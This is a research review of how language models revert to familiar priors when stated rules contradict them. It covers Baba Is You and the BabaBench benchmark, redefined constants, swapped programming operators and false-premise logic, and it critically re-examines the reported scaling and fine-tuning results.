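# Prior-reversion in language-model agents when rules change, and whether fine-tuning on contrasting counterfactual examples reduces it

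## What it means to revert to a prior when the rules change

Language models pick up expectations from their training text about how things behave, such as that walls block the way, lava kills, and a key opens a chest. Such an expectation is called a prior. A model reverts to its prior when a task sets a rule that contradicts it and the model keeps acting as if the familiar rule held.

The puzzle game Baba Is You offers a simple example of reverting to a prior. While the word blocks WALL, IS and STOP lie in a row on the board, nothing can walk through a wall. Replacing STOP with PASS makes walls passable. A language model steering Baba, the creature the player usually controls, now has WALL IS PASS in its list of active rules, but it still takes the long way around the wall.

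Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Code over Words*, call this failure semantic inertia. They report that fine-tuning a model on pairs of examples with the same board and opposite rules reduces it more than ordinary fine-tuning does. To judge that claim, we first need to distinguish reversion to a prior from the other possible causes of the walk around the wall.

### How the game works

Arvi Teikari, a Finnish developer, released the game Baba Is You in 2019. Each level is a single-screen grid of objects (Baba, walls, rocks, lava, a flag) and word blocks. According to *Baba is LLM* (van Wetten, Plaat and van Duijn, 2025), a rule takes effect when a noun, a verb such as IS, and a property or second noun line up, left to right or top to bottom. The rule lapses as soon as a block leaves the line, so the player can change the rules by pushing word blocks. Some blocks sit in corners where the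 player can't move them, which makes their rule permanent for that level.

YOU marks what the player controls, so WALL IS YOU lets the player control the walls. WIN marks the goal, and the level ends when something that is YOU touches something that is WIN, or when one object is both. STOP makes an object impassable and PUSH makes it movable. An object with SINK destroys itself and whatever touches it, and a HOT object destroys a MELT one. Replacing the property with a second noun transforms the object, so ROCK IS FLAG turns every rock into a flag.

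Objects have no behaviour of their own, so Baba can walk across a wall that no rule applies to. Breaking up WALL IS STOP is therefore enough to open the walls, and WALL IS PASS only makes this explicit.

Xu and colleagues put the same point in notation. The next state of the board depends on the current state *s*, the action *a* and the set of active rules *R*:

*s′ = T(s, a; R)*

In most games *R* is fixed, so players don't need to keep track of it, but in Baba Is You it changes whenever a word block moves. An agent reverts to its prior when it plans as if *R* contained the familiar rules, even though different rules are in force. The models in these experiments receive the board as a grid of characters, usually with the active rules listed as text. Xu and colleagues ask for the answer as a sequence of moves (UP, DOWN, LEFT or RIGHT).

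### Weights, context and training

A language model draws on its weights and its context. Its weights are numbers set during pretraining, and they stay the same while the model is in use. Its context is the text it is currently given, which includes the instructions, the board, the rules and perhaps a record of earlier moves. A prior comes from the weights. A counterfactual rule, such as WALL IS PASS or LAVA IS SAFE, holds in the task and contradicts the prior. Prior-reversion means acting on the prior after the current rules or evidence have contradicted it. The term "semantic inertia" refers to the same behaviour but attributes it to the model's failure to inhibit an association from pretraining.

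"Reversion" applies only when the prior contradicts the stated rules. Relying on a prior for something the rules don't cover is often sensible, and the two cases can be hard to distinguish. Van Wetten and colleagues report an error by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on a level with a rock that no rule mentioned. The model concluded that the rock blocked Baba's way and proposed making ROCK IS PUSH. In the game, such a rock blocks nothing, so the model seems to have relied on a prior about rocks. But the study's basic prompt defines STOP as making an object impassable and doesn't cover how an object without a rule behaves, so GPT-4o may have been filling a gap in the instructions.

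In this literature, an agent is a language model run in a loop. The model picks an action, the environment carries it out, the result goes into the context, and the model picks again.

Prompting changes only the model's context, while fine-tuning changes its weights by training it further on a smaller set of examples. Ordinary fine-tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, raises the probability of the correct output for each input, treating each example separately. Paired counterfactual fine-tuning uses pairs of examples that show the same board under different rules, WALL IS STOP in one and WALL IS PASS in the other, each with its own correct output.

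### Three ways to meet a contradictory rule

In this report, a "rule stated from the start" is one that contradicts the prior from the first line of the prompt and does not change afterwards. For example, the agent might read WALL IS PASS before its first move.

A visible rule change happens partway through a game. For example, WALL IS STOP holds for ten moves, then a block slides into place and the list of active rules shows WALL IS PASS. The agent may have caused the change itself, as in many levels of Baba Is You, or somebody else may have.

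A hidden change is a rule change that the agent isn't told about. The agent has to infer it when moves that used to work fail. Baba Is You normally has no hidden changes because every rule is written on the board, so researchers study them with other tasks.

Much of the evidence on language models concerns rules stated from the start, whereas this report asks about rules that change, whether visibly or not. Research on people suggests that the difference matters. *Executive Functions* (Diamond, 2013), a review of the psychology of self-control and mental flexibility, reports that adults perform no worse over a whole block of trials when they must always press on the side opposite a stimulus, even though their natural tendency is to press on the same side. They find switching back and forth between rules far harder. A model could likewise follow a strange rule well when given it at the start,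 but stumble when the rule is introduced partway through.

The contents of the agent's context also matter. If each turn's prompt contains only the current board and rules, no trace of the old rule remains, and a visible change becomes a new case of a rule stated from the start. The system that Xu and colleagues built works this way, treating a rule change in the middle of a level as a new input and keeping no conversational history. This design is reasonable, but it removes part of the difficulty of a rule change.

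### Three causes of the same wrong move

The agent that walks around a passable wall may have reverted to its prior. It may instead be perseverating, which means continuing with a rule or routine it learned earlier in the same session, for example because walls did block the way ten moves ago. Or it may be unable to plan a route or read the board, in which case its beliefs about walls explain little of its behavior.

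Failures of reading and planning are common in this game. Van Wetten and colleagues gave six models 14 fairly easy levels and sorted the errors in the models' written reasoning by hand. The smaller models, from the Mistral and OLMo families, invented objects that were not on the grid and confused word blocks with the things they name. Mixtral 8x7B planned to create BABA IS MOVE so that Baba could walk, though Baba can already walk. GPT-4o did better but had trouble with rules laid out vertically, and on two levels it proposed breaking rules that cannot be broken. These models are old, so their error rates tell us little about current ones, but the kinds of error are still instructive. An agent that overlooks a vertical WALL IS PASS will walk around the wall because it assumes from pretraining that walls block movement, but it never read the rule that would override that assumption.

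Misreading the rules cannot explain every case. Xu and colleagues read through the reasoning of o1-preview, an OpenAI model that works through problems at length before answering, and found that it occasionally identified the correct rule, such as WALL IS YOU, but still produced what they call a STOP action as its final step. They do not report how often this happened.

A success rate alone is not enough to tell the causes apart. A level might have Baba on the left, the flag on the right and a column of walls between them, with one gap far down the column. Under WALL IS PASS, the best route runs straight through the walls. An agent that still treats walls as solid could take the longer route through the gap and reach the flag, so its run would count as a success despite the reversion. If the walls sealed off the flag completely, that agent would fail, but an agent that wandered at random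 would fail too.

The test should therefore record which action the agent took. On the square beside the wall, RIGHT follows the rule and DOWN begins the detour that the prior suggests. In one of their experiments, Xu and colleagues label actions this way and compute an adaptation score, which is the probability the model gives to the action the rule requires minus the probability it gives to the action the prior suggests. A negative score means the model gives the prior's action the higher probability.

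Testing for prior-reversion also requires a matched level with familiar rules. On the same map under WALL IS STOP, a competent agent should find the gap. If it cannot, its failure under WALL IS PASS is no evidence about priors. An agent that manages this longer route but fails to take the shorter one under WALL IS PASS is harder to dismiss as a weak planner. BabaBench, Xu and colleagues' set of test levels, includes a tier with familiar rules as a control of this kind. How much such a tier can rule out depends on how closely its maps match the ones with unfamiliar rules.

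The remaining check is to rename the wall DAX, a word with almost no associations, and change nothing else. If the detours disappear, the word "wall" was responsible. Xu and colleagues repeated some scenarios with identities swapped, such as BABA for ROCK, and found the same trends, but this is a weaker check than a nonsense word would be because "rock" has associations of its own.

Perseveration, or continuing to follow the earlier rule, needs separate treatment because the most obvious experiment cannot distinguish it from prior-reversion. When WALL IS STOP changes to WALL IS PASS, an agent would take the same detour whether it followed the earlier rule or its prior. The two causes predict different moves only if the order of the rules or the name of the object changes. In the table, "through" means heading straight across the column and "gap" means taking the detour.

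| Rules in the level | Correct move | Agent that reverts to its prior | Agent that perseverates |
|---|---|---|---|
| WALL IS STOP throughout | gap | gap | gap |
| WALL IS PASS from the start | through | gap | through (no earlier rule to continue) |
| WALL IS STOP, then WALL IS PASS | through | gap | gap |
| WALL IS PASS, then WALL IS STOP | gap | gap | through |
| DAX IS STOP, then DAX IS PASS | through | through | gap |

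An agent that cannot plan or read the board should make mistakes on any row, including the top one. On the fourth row, an agent that reverts to its prior gets the right answer only because the rules have changed back to the familiar ones. A benchmark that tested only such changes would make this agent look adaptable.

### Where the psychological terms come from

Xu and colleagues borrow their terms from experiments on people. Inhibitory control is the ability to suppress a habitual response or, in Diamond's definition, to "override a strong internal predisposition or external lure" and do what the situation calls for instead.

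The classic demonstration is the Stroop task. In *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions*, Stroop (1935) asked 100 students to name colours aloud. They took 63.3 seconds on average to name the colours of 100 solid squares, but 110.3 seconds, or 74 percent longer, to name the ink colours of words that spelled other colours, such as "red" printed in blue. Clashing ink had little effect on reading. In a separate group it added 2.3 seconds per 100 words, a difference Stroop considered unreliable. The stronger habit, reading, interfered with the weaker one, naming colours. Stroop noted that earlier experimenters had drilled people in one response and then demanded another, a method that made perseveration likely. His own subjects already had the habit of reading when they arrived, much as a model already has a prior from pretraining.

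Functional fixedness is the difficulty of seeing a familiar object in a new role. In Karl Duncker's candle problem, people have to fix a candle to a wall with a box of tacks and some matches. The solution is to empty the box and tack it up as a shelf, but many people miss it because they see the box as a container. The parallel with WALL IS PASS is imperfect, because Duncker's subjects aren't told that the box can be a shelf and have to discover it themselves.

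In the Wisconsin card sorting test, the rule change is hidden. People sort cards by colour, shape or number, and learn which one counts only from hearing whether each choice was right. Then the criterion changes, and those who keep sorting by the old one are perseverating. Researchers have since given language models similar tests. In a version for small children, the change is visible. Diamond recounts that three-year-olds sort flawlessly by colour or by shape, then fail to switch when the experimenter asks for the other, even though they know the new rule and the experimenter reminds them of it on every trial. In the terms above, these children perseverate, because they were using the old rule a few minutes earlier, although the name for their failure, "attentional inertia", sounds much like semantic inertia. Like o1-preview, they can know the right rule and still act on another.

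Language models and people may make similar errors through different mechanisms, and researchers still dispute the human one. MacLeod, in *In Opposition to Inhibition*, calls the evidence for inhibition "far from unequivocal" and counts the Stroop effect among the doubtful cases. Diamond describes a view, universal among researchers who build computational models of these tasks, that people don't need to suppress anything, because the right response wins out over the others if they hold the goal firmly enough in mind. Other researchers find that people can lose the ability to suppress a distraction while keeping the ability to focus on a target, which suggests two separate processes. Likewise, a language model that walks through the wall may have suppressed its expectation about walls, or it may have given the stated rule more weight without weakening the expectation, and its moves would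 look the same either way.

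## Text tests that set the familiar answer against the answer the rule requires

In the simplest test for prior-reversion, a model is given one situation and a rule that contradicts its prior, and it answers once. Perseveration therefore can't explain a wrong answer, and bad planning is unlikely to. Researchers have based such tests on game boards, physical constants, programming languages and logic problems.

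### The adaptation score

As Xu and colleagues write it, with *S* standing for everything in the prompt, the adaptation score is

*ΔP = P(rule action | S) − P(prior action | S)*

In the earlier example of Baba beside the passable wall, suppose the rule requires RIGHT and the prior favors DOWN. A model that gives RIGHT a probability of 0.30 and DOWN 0.50 scores −0.20. So does a model that gives RIGHT 0.02 and DOWN 0.22, although it puts the remaining 0.76 on other moves. A score near zero is also ambiguous, because the model may split most of its probability between RIGHT and DOWN or spread it evenly across all the moves.

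The researchers prepared 45 scenarios by hand, with rules such as LAVA IS SAFE and WALL IS YOU, and gave each one to every model in two forms. The plain-language prompt contains the rule as a sentence, a list of the four moves and a question about which is correct under the current rules. The code-like prompt contains the rule as an assignment ('Wall': 'You') and a question about which action is valid according to the transition function. No program runs in either case. The score uses the probability the model gives each move as its next word, so the model cannot reason first.

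The table gives mean scores with 95 percent confidence intervals. Model size is the number of parameters, or individual weights. The Pythia models were trained only to predict text, while the Llama-3 and Qwen3 models were also trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Plain-language prompt | Code-like prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.155 (0.103 to 0.208) | 0.018 (0.013 to 0.024) |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.030 (−0.012 to 0.072) | 0.091 (0.014 to 0.168) |
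| Pythia 12B | −0.112 (−0.201 to −0.022) | 0.180 (0.083 to 0.278) |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.484 (0.389 to 0.578) | 0.098 (0.011 to 0.186) |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.172 (0.053 to 0.291) | 0.160 (0.066 to 0.254) |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.089 (−0.026 to 0.203) | 0.252 (0.162 to 0.342) |
| Llama-3 1B | −0.098 (−0.198 to 0.002) | 0.091 (0.010 to 0.172) |
| Llama-3 3B | −0.096 (−0.164 to −0.028) | 0.145 (0.091 to 0.198) |
| Llama-3 8B | −0.157 (−0.269 to −0.045) | 0.223 (0.140 to 0.307) |
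| Llama-3 70B | −0.183 (−0.299 to −0.067) | 0.290 (0.199 to 0.381) |

### Do larger models revert more?

Xu and colleagues interpret the plain-language column as inverse scaling, meaning that performance gets worse as models get larger. Two of the three families decline clearly. Between the smallest and largest model, the score falls by 0.27 for Pythia and by 0.40 for Qwen3, and each fall is about five times its standard error (treating the two models' scores as independent). Most of the Qwen3 decline comes between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. The further drop to 32 billion is about as large as its standard error, so it could easily be noise. Qwen3's score also never turns negative, so the family shows no semantic inertia on average by the paper's criterion, which requires a negative score.

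In the text, Xu and colleagues illustrate the trend with Llama-3, where the evidence is weakest. The score falls by 0.026 from 8 to 70 billion parameters, with a standard error of about 0.08. Even the 0.085 gap between the 1-billion and 70-billion models is only slightly larger than its standard error. Every model answered the same 45 scenarios, so comparing scores scenario by scenario might detect a smaller difference, but the paper doesn't report that comparison. Xu and colleagues say their t-tests confirm most of the scaling trends, but each test checks only whether one model's mean differs from zero, so every model in a family could pass without any trend across sizes.

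Qwen3 0.6B has the highest score in the table, but it is hard to believe that it follows WALL IS YOU better than a model fifty times its size. It may choose the correct move for some shallow reason, such as a bias towards the word RIGHT. Xu and colleagues shuffled the order of the options, which guards against a preference for whichever comes first but not against a preference for a particular word. Running the same boards under familiar rules would settle this, because a model that was following the rule would change its move, but they report no such scores. Part of the decline in Pythia and Qwen3 could therefore come from small models scoring well by luck, rather than from larger models relying more on their priors.

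The code-like prompts give more consistent results. Scores rise with model size in all three families, by 0.15 to 0.20 from smallest to largest, and each rise is at least two and a half times its standard error. Switching from the plain-language prompt to the code-like one raises Llama-3 70B's score from −0.183 to 0.290, a change far too large to be chance. The cause is less certain because the question is also worded differently in the two prompts. "Valid according to the transition function" directs the model to the formal rules more explicitly than "correct under the current rules" does, so a plain-language prompt with the more explicit wording might produce some of the same gain.

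The idea that larger models have more trouble overriding their priors predates this probe. *Inverse Scaling* (Ian McKenzie and colleagues, 2023) describes the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that collected tasks on which larger models do worse. One entry, by Xudong Shen, tells the model to redefine π as 462 and then asks for the first digit of π, with 4 and 3 as the options. In every series of models, the smallest scored above chance, but in more than half, the largest scored at or below chance. These included Chinchilla and PaLM, the two biggest models tested. Both date from 2022, so the result does not describe current systems.

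*The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) tests the same problem in Python. The prompt swaps two built-in functions, `len` (which measures length) and `print`, and then asks for a function that prints the length of something. The correct line is now `len(print(x))`, but language models preferred the usual `print(len(x))`, and this task too showed inverse scaling. Xu and colleagues explain their code-like prompts by arguing that code strips words of their associations, but `len` and `print` are code and have strong associations of their own. Code may help with walls mainly because few programs in the pretraining data give a variable called Wall any particular role.

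### Redefined constants and units

*Pitfalls of Scale* (Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) extended the π question to 15 constants and a similar set of measurement units, and tested 19 models. Some prompts assign a new value ("redefine π as 500"), and others swap one constant for another. The questions have three levels of difficulty. The easiest mostly require only a first digit, the middle level requires a simple calculation, and the hardest require several steps, such as calculating the surface area of the Earth. An answer counts as anchored if the model got the question right before the redefinition and wrong after it.

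On the hardest questions with the most extreme swaps, anchoring rises steeply with model size. Llama 8B anchored on 3 of the 15 questions when answering in its own words, Llama 70B on 5 and Llama 405B on 8. With multiple-choice answers, the counts were 3, 11 and 14. Mistral's models show the same pattern. But on medium-difficulty questions, with the same swaps and free answers, the Llama counts fall with model size, from 4 to 2 to 1. On the easiest questions with assigned values, they are 0, 1 and 0.

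Part of the rise in anchoring on hard questions comes from how the researchers count it. A model that can't work out the Earth's surface area before the redefinition has no correct answer to lose, so weaker models have less room to anchor. Consistent with this, Stringli and colleagues find that on the hardest questions, above all those with swaps, the models that did better before the redefinition anchored more, whereas on easier questions the relation was weak or reversed. As worded, their definition would also count a model that accepted the new value but then made an arithmetic error, which is easy to do when π has been redefined as Planck's constant.

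The hard questions are also ambiguous. Redefining a symbol doesn't change the size of the Earth, so a model that gives the ordinary surface area may have understood the instruction but taken it to be about notation. The expected answer requires the model to put the new value into the old formula. Baba Is You avoids this ambiguity because the game lets Baba walk through walls when WALL IS PASS is active.

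### Operators with new meanings

Programming languages allow a stricter test because each symbol has a formal definition. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote complete rules for a small C-like language, gave them to 11 models along with a program, and asked for the final value of every variable. In one version, the familiar operators swap meanings, so that + subtracts and − adds. In another, rare symbols from the Caucasian Albanian script replace the operators and keywords, so the model can learn their meanings only from the supplied rules.

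Like the nonsense word DAX in the wall example, the rare symbols make the task unfamiliar without setting a prior against the rule. A model that succeeds with them but fails on the swapped operators therefore probably has trouble with the prior. The researchers also checked that the models could read the notation by asking them to match single rules with English descriptions. Most models scored close to 100 percent on both ordinary and swapped rules.

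The next table shows the percentage of short, human-written programs that some of the models got completely right. Each cell has two figures because the researchers wrote the rules in two notations. The first figure is for the K framework, which describes execution in larger steps, and the second is for small-step semantics, which breaks execution into the smallest steps.

| Model | Ordinary rules | Swapped operators | Rare symbols |
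|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B, told to reason step by step | 75 / 77 | 3 / 2 | 56 / 48 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 93 / 95 | 21 / 3 | 72 / 77 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 / 98 | 71 / 7 | 82 / 86 |
| o3-mini | 100 / 100 | 41 / 63 | 84 / 95 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99 / 100 | 79 / 79 | 94 / 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 / 99 | 97 / 98 | 94 / 100 |

The first row is typical of the four models without special training in reasoning. When they answered at once, they got 24 to 33 percent right under ordinary rules and 4 to 6 percent under swapped ones. With step-by-step reasoning, they got 65 to 78 percent right under ordinary rules, but their scores under swapped rules were still only 2 to 8 percent. A model that traced each program correctly but kept reading + as addition would also score close to zero under swapped rules. This is probably what happened, since the models scored much better with rare symbols, but it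 can't be proved from results that show only whether the final values were right.

The other five rows are reasoning models, trained to work at length before they answer, and their results vary widely. DeepSeek-Qwen 32B nearly always traced an ordinary program correctly and nearly always failed a swapped one. QwQ 32B overrode its prior most of the time when the rules came in one notation and hardly ever when they came in the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro did almost as well on swapped programs as on ordinary ones. Extended reasoning therefore doesn't ensure that a model follows an altered rule, and the o1-preview transcripts in which the model states the right rule and then makes the wrong move suggest the same. But Gemini's scores show that at least one language model can override a strong prior when it is given the rule.

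These results give little support to inverse scaling. When operators were swapped, the larger of two related models usually did about as well as the smaller one, or better. DeepSeek-Qwen with 14 billion parameters scored 2 percent in both notations, while the 32-billion version scored 21 percent in one notation and 3 percent in the other.

*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, October 2026), by several members of the same team, tested open-weight models on a simpler task. The models had to predict whether a program would run or stop with an error, and which rule it would break. On short programs, accuracy fell by a median of 19 percentage points with swapped operators and by 32 with novel symbols. The larger drop with novel symbols, which carry no prior, seems at first to contradict the team's earlier results.

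The task's design explains much of this. A sixth of the programs are valid, and the rest are split equally among five errors: a `break` outside a loop, a `continue` outside a loop, division by zero, taking a remainder by zero, and use of an undeclared variable. The swap exchanges multiplication and division but leaves `break`, `continue` and the remainder operator alone. A model could therefore ignore the swap completely and still do well on everything except division by zero, losing about 17 points. Accuracy on division by zero did fall under the swap. The novel symbols, by contrast, also replace `break` and `continue`, and the models had particular trouble recognising those errors. So the 19-point drop may hide nearly complete reversion on the few programs where the prior matters.

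For the same reason, the test reveals little about the effect of model size. When answering directly under one notation, the Ministral 3 models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters got 47, 66 and 75 percent right with swapped operators. Most of that improvement must come from programs that the swap doesn't affect. These scores were 14, 11 and 15 points lower than under ordinary rules, with no trend by size.

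### False premises and partial overrides

In logic tests, the premises serve as the rule, and the prior is a belief about whether the conclusion is true. Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, built arguments from simple hierarchies, such as Siamese cats, cats and felines. They reversed half of the hierarchies, so that an argument might validly conclude that all cats are Siamese, and told the models to reason only from the premises. Across 11 models and six datasets, accuracy averaged 72 percent when the conclusion agreed with common knowledge and 58 percent when it didn't.

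That gap hardly changed as the researchers lengthened the chain of reasoning, but it depended heavily on the form of the argument. It was small for "if A then B; A; therefore B", but exceeded 30 points for "A or B; not A; therefore B" and for another form involving negation. The effects of a difficult argument and a strong prior seem to compound, which makes it hard to say how much of an error is due to the prior.

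Joishy and colleagues also tried a remedy that doesn't change the model's weights. They asked the model whether the conclusion was believable, then asked in a separate turn whether it followed logically. This halved the gap to 7 points. Putting both questions in a single prompt brought no improvement, so the model apparently has to write down its judgement about the facts before it judges the logic.

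All these tests mark an answer right or wrong, but a model can also partly follow a rule. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Use the Scale They Are Given* (2026), researchers showed videos to eight vision-language models, stated the scale of the scene, and asked for a size, speed or acceleration. They then multiplied the stated scale by factors from 0.01 to 100. When the stated scale grows tenfold, an answer that depends only on it should too, but for four of the eight models it typically grew about fivefold. The answers were closest to what the scale required when the researchers removed the background from the clips and furthest from it with ordinary internet footage, as one would expect if familiar surroundings pull answers back towards realistic values.

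In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) gave six newer language models 220 open-ended questions, such as what would have followed if smartphones had never caught on. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.62 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.11. The researchers observed answers drifting from the premise back to the real world. However, another language model does the marking, and the overall score also penalises missing mechanisms, gaps in causal chains and overconfidence, so it can't be used to estimate how often a model reverts to its priors.

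### From one answer to a whole game

A model's answer to a single question can show that a familiar word or symbol changes its behavior even when the rule is still in its context. This isolates the effect better than a full game does, because the model doesn't have to plan a long route or stay consistent with earlier moves. It is harder to predict from such answers how well an agent will perform over many moves, and the prediction could be too high or too low.

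Small error rates can compound. On a level with ten places where any mistake is fatal, an agent that follows the rule nine times in ten finishes about 35 percent of the time. The result also depends on how the agent turns probabilities into moves. If it always takes the most likely move, changing the adaptation score between the two leading moves from −0.02 to +0.02 changes its choice from always wrong to always right. An average over 45 scenarios doesn't show how many fall on each side of zero. Agents also usually reason before they act, which the next-word score doesn't measure.

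Length alone can reveal reversion that a short test misses. Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost perfect with swapped operators on short programs, but on machine-generated programs that typically ran to about 800 lines, it got only 26 and 39 percent right in the two notations. On those same long programs, it scored 69 percent under ordinary rules and just under 50 percent with rare symbols. Much of the decline therefore came from the programs' length and the unfamiliar rules, while the conflict with the prior lowered accuracy by a further 23 points in one notation and 8 in the other. But when Thimmaiah and colleagues asked for a full record of every step in a short program under the small-step rules, Gemini had trouble writing it out whatever the operators meant, scoring 32 percent with ordinary operators and 35 percent with swapped ones.

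An agent also gets feedback, which no single question provides. If it tries to walk through a wall under WALL IS PASS, it succeeds and gains new evidence for the rule. But an agent that follows its prior about walls avoids them, as it would lava. It takes the detour and sees nothing on the board to suggest that it made a mistake.

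## Game trials in which stated rules contradict familiar ones

A full game tests whether a model can base a whole plan on an unfamiliar rule, but the model can also fail for many reasons unrelated to its priors.

Researchers first used Baba Is You to test a slightly different skill, rewriting rules. *Baba Is AI* (Cloos, Jens and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o and two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 on small puzzles based on the game. All three models failed badly when a solution required changing and combining rules. BALROG, a collection of games for testing language models, later turned 40 such puzzles into text. In one puzzle described on BALROG's *Baba Is AI* page, the player must break WALL IS STOP, form DOOR IS WIN and walk to the green door.

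Van Wetten and colleagues also fine-tuned two of their smaller models, Mistral and OLMo, on text and level data from the game. The models became better at analysing levels, but their solutions did not improve significantly. General training on the game therefore seems to do little to improve play, although this training did not use pairs of opposite rules.

Xu and colleagues argue that the earlier Baba Is You tests either were too easy or lacked paired comparisons. They built BabaBench to fix both problems.

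### How BabaBench works

BabaBench has three tiers. The 45 test levels in tier 1 use familiar rules such as WALL IS STOP and FLAG IS WIN. The 45 in tier 2 use rules that contradict priors, such as LAVA IS SAFE or WALL IS YOU, and these hold from the start. In the 50 levels of tier 3, the rules change during play.

In tier 3, the agent usually changes the rules itself. A typical level cannot be won under its opening rules, so the agent has to push word blocks together to form WALL IS PASS and walk through the wall. In some levels it must then undo the rule to stop a pursuer from following. The agent can therefore fail to think of the change, to work out the pushes or to act on the result.

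In Xu and colleagues' sample prompt, Baba stands in a small walled room with a rock and then a flag to its right. Pressing RIGHT twice wins the level, because the first press pushes the rock onto the flag and the second pushes the rock off and moves Baba onto the flag. The prompt explains YOU and WIN but doesn't define STOP or PUSH, so the model has to know the game or guess what they mean.

The model writes its complete list of moves before the game carries out any of them, so it gets no feedback and is not an agent in the sense of a model run in a loop. This matters most in tier 3. After the model plans the pushes that form WALL IS PASS, its prompt still lists WALL IS STOP as active, so it has to work out the new board and rule without seeing them. If it then plans a detour, it may have reverted to its prior about walls or relied on the outdated list in its prompt.

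### What the prompted models scored

Each cell in the table gives two percentages of levels solved. The first is for models that wrote out their moves, and the second is for the same models when they wrote a Python program instead. For the Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS models, the first figure comes from prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

| Player | Tier 1 (familiar) | Tier 2 (contradictory) | Tier 3 (changing) |
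|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.8 / 68.9 | 13.3 / 31.1 | 8.0 / 30.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.2 / 71.1 | 13.3 / 31.1 | 10.0 / 28.0 |
| o1-preview | 57.8 / 62.2 | 11.1 / 26.7 | 12.0 / 30.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.8 / 40.0 | 13.3 / 31.1 | 8.0 / 36.0 |
| Llama-3 70B | 17.8 / 53.3 | 6.7 / 26.7 | 8.0 / 18.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28.9 / 62.2 | 20.0 / 53.3 | 6.7 / 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.3 / 13.3 | 6.7 / 11.1 | 4.0 / 4.0 |
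| GPT-OSS 120B | 8.9 / 6.7 | 2.2 / 6.7 | 4.0 / 8.0 |
| People | 95.6 | 82.2 | 78.0 |

The first three rows are the best evidence in this benchmark that contradictory rules lower performance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 26 of the 45 familiar levels and 6 of the 45 contradictory ones when it wrote out its moves, a drop of about five times its standard error. Gemini 3 Pro and o1-preview fell by similar amounts. All three could read the map and plan a route in more than half of the familiar levels, so a general inability to play the game doesn't explain the drop.

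The contradictory levels might still be harder for reasons unrelated to priors. Xu and colleagues call the levels in the two tiers paired but don't say whether each tier 2 level is a tier 1 map with only the rules changed. Even on the same map, a new rule can create a different puzzle. Under WALL IS YOU, for example, the player moves every piece of wall at once, which is harder to keep track of than a single Baba.

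People also did worse in tier 2, solving 37 levels compared with 43 in tier 1, but their drop was much smaller. People also expect walls to stand still, so we can't use their scores to distinguish between the two explanations either. The participants watched a tutorial video first, and Xu and colleagues don't report how many there were.

Claude's reasoning grew from about 1,200 tokens (word fragments) per level in tier 1 to 3,300 in tier 2, and Gemini's from 1,400 to 2,100. Xu and colleagues interpret the increase as the effort of suppressing a prior, but a harder puzzle would also require more reasoning.

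The results from the weaker models are less informative. GPT-OSS 120B solved four familiar levels and one contradictory level, so its score had little room to fall. DeepSeek-V3.2 went from eight to six, but its reasoning in tier 2 averaged 16,000 tokens, the maximum. Many of its failures there may have occurred because it ran out of tokens.

### Larger models did better in play

The next-word probes in the previous section suggested that larger models have more trouble with contradictory rules. In BabaBench, the larger model did better in the one family tested at two sizes. With step-by-step reasoning, Qwen2.5 72B solved 9 tier 2 levels (20.0 percent) and the 7B model solved 3 (6.7 percent), a difference of just under two standard errors. When the models wrote programs, the 72B model solved 24 levels and the 7B model solved 5, a difference far too large to be chance. The larger model also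 kept more of its tier 1 performance under both methods.

The tier 2 results can't show that performance declines with model size, because the benchmark includes no smaller model from the GPT-OSS or Llama-3 family. Xu and colleagues present the results as confirmation of inverse scaling because GPT-OSS 120B and Llama-3 70B scored little better than small models. But GPT-OSS 120B was also almost as poor at the familiar levels.

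The probe and game results could both be correct. They came from different generations of Qwen, and the probes allowed no reasoning before the answer. A larger model could have a stronger bias towards the familiar move and still solve more levels, because it is better at overcoming that bias through reasoning and at planning the rest of the route.

### Does it help to write the rules in another form?

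Xu and colleagues also gave Gemini 3 Pro the levels in four formats. The first three were plain language, a structured table of the rules, and PDDL, a formal notation that planning software uses to describe actions and their effects. In the fourth, the model wrote code, without any fine-tuning.

| Format | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language | 62.2 | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| Rule table | 75.6 | 40.0 | 20.0 |
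| PDDL | 71.1 | 26.7 | 18.0 |
| Code | 71.1 | 31.1 | 28.0 |

They conclude that "executability, not syntax, is the key driver". They argue that a model can read a rule in a table and still fall back on its prior, but a program that has to run forces it to resolve the contradiction.

If that were right, Gemini should have done better with code than with the table on contradictory rules. In tier 2 it solved 14 levels with code and 18 with the table, and in tier 3 it solved 14 with code and 10 with the table. Each difference is only four levels, or about one standard error, which is too small to rank the two formats. The table did improve on plain language in tier 2, where the levels were designed to test inhibition. Gemini solved 6 of those levels with plain language and 18 with the table, a difference of about three standard errors. This was the largest gain in that tier, even though a table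 of rules can't be executed.

The main evidence for executability is the fifth column, where LCV scored 75.6 percent on tier 2. Xu and colleagues describe the comparison as using Gemini 3 Pro, but the LCV scores come from their fine-tuned 7B Qwen model working with a search algorithm. LCV therefore differs from the other columns in its model, training and method of finding a route, and any of these could explain its higher score.

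Their own probe also counts against executability as the whole explanation, because the code-like prompts there helped the Llama-3 models although no program ran.

Running a program may help simply because a computer tracks every object's position without error, while a model that writes out moves has to update those positions itself after every push. This would matter most in tier 3, where the code format did best. Giving Gemini's reading of the rule table to the same search algorithm would show how much of the advantage comes from accurate tracking.

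The prompts may also have affected the comparison. The sample plain-language prompt uses capital letters for word blocks and small letters for objects. The sample coding prompt uses the same map but lists the capitals as objects and the small letters as "icons/text blocks". If the models in the code condition received that legend, some may have failed because they confused walls with the word WALL, and the scores would understate what code can do.

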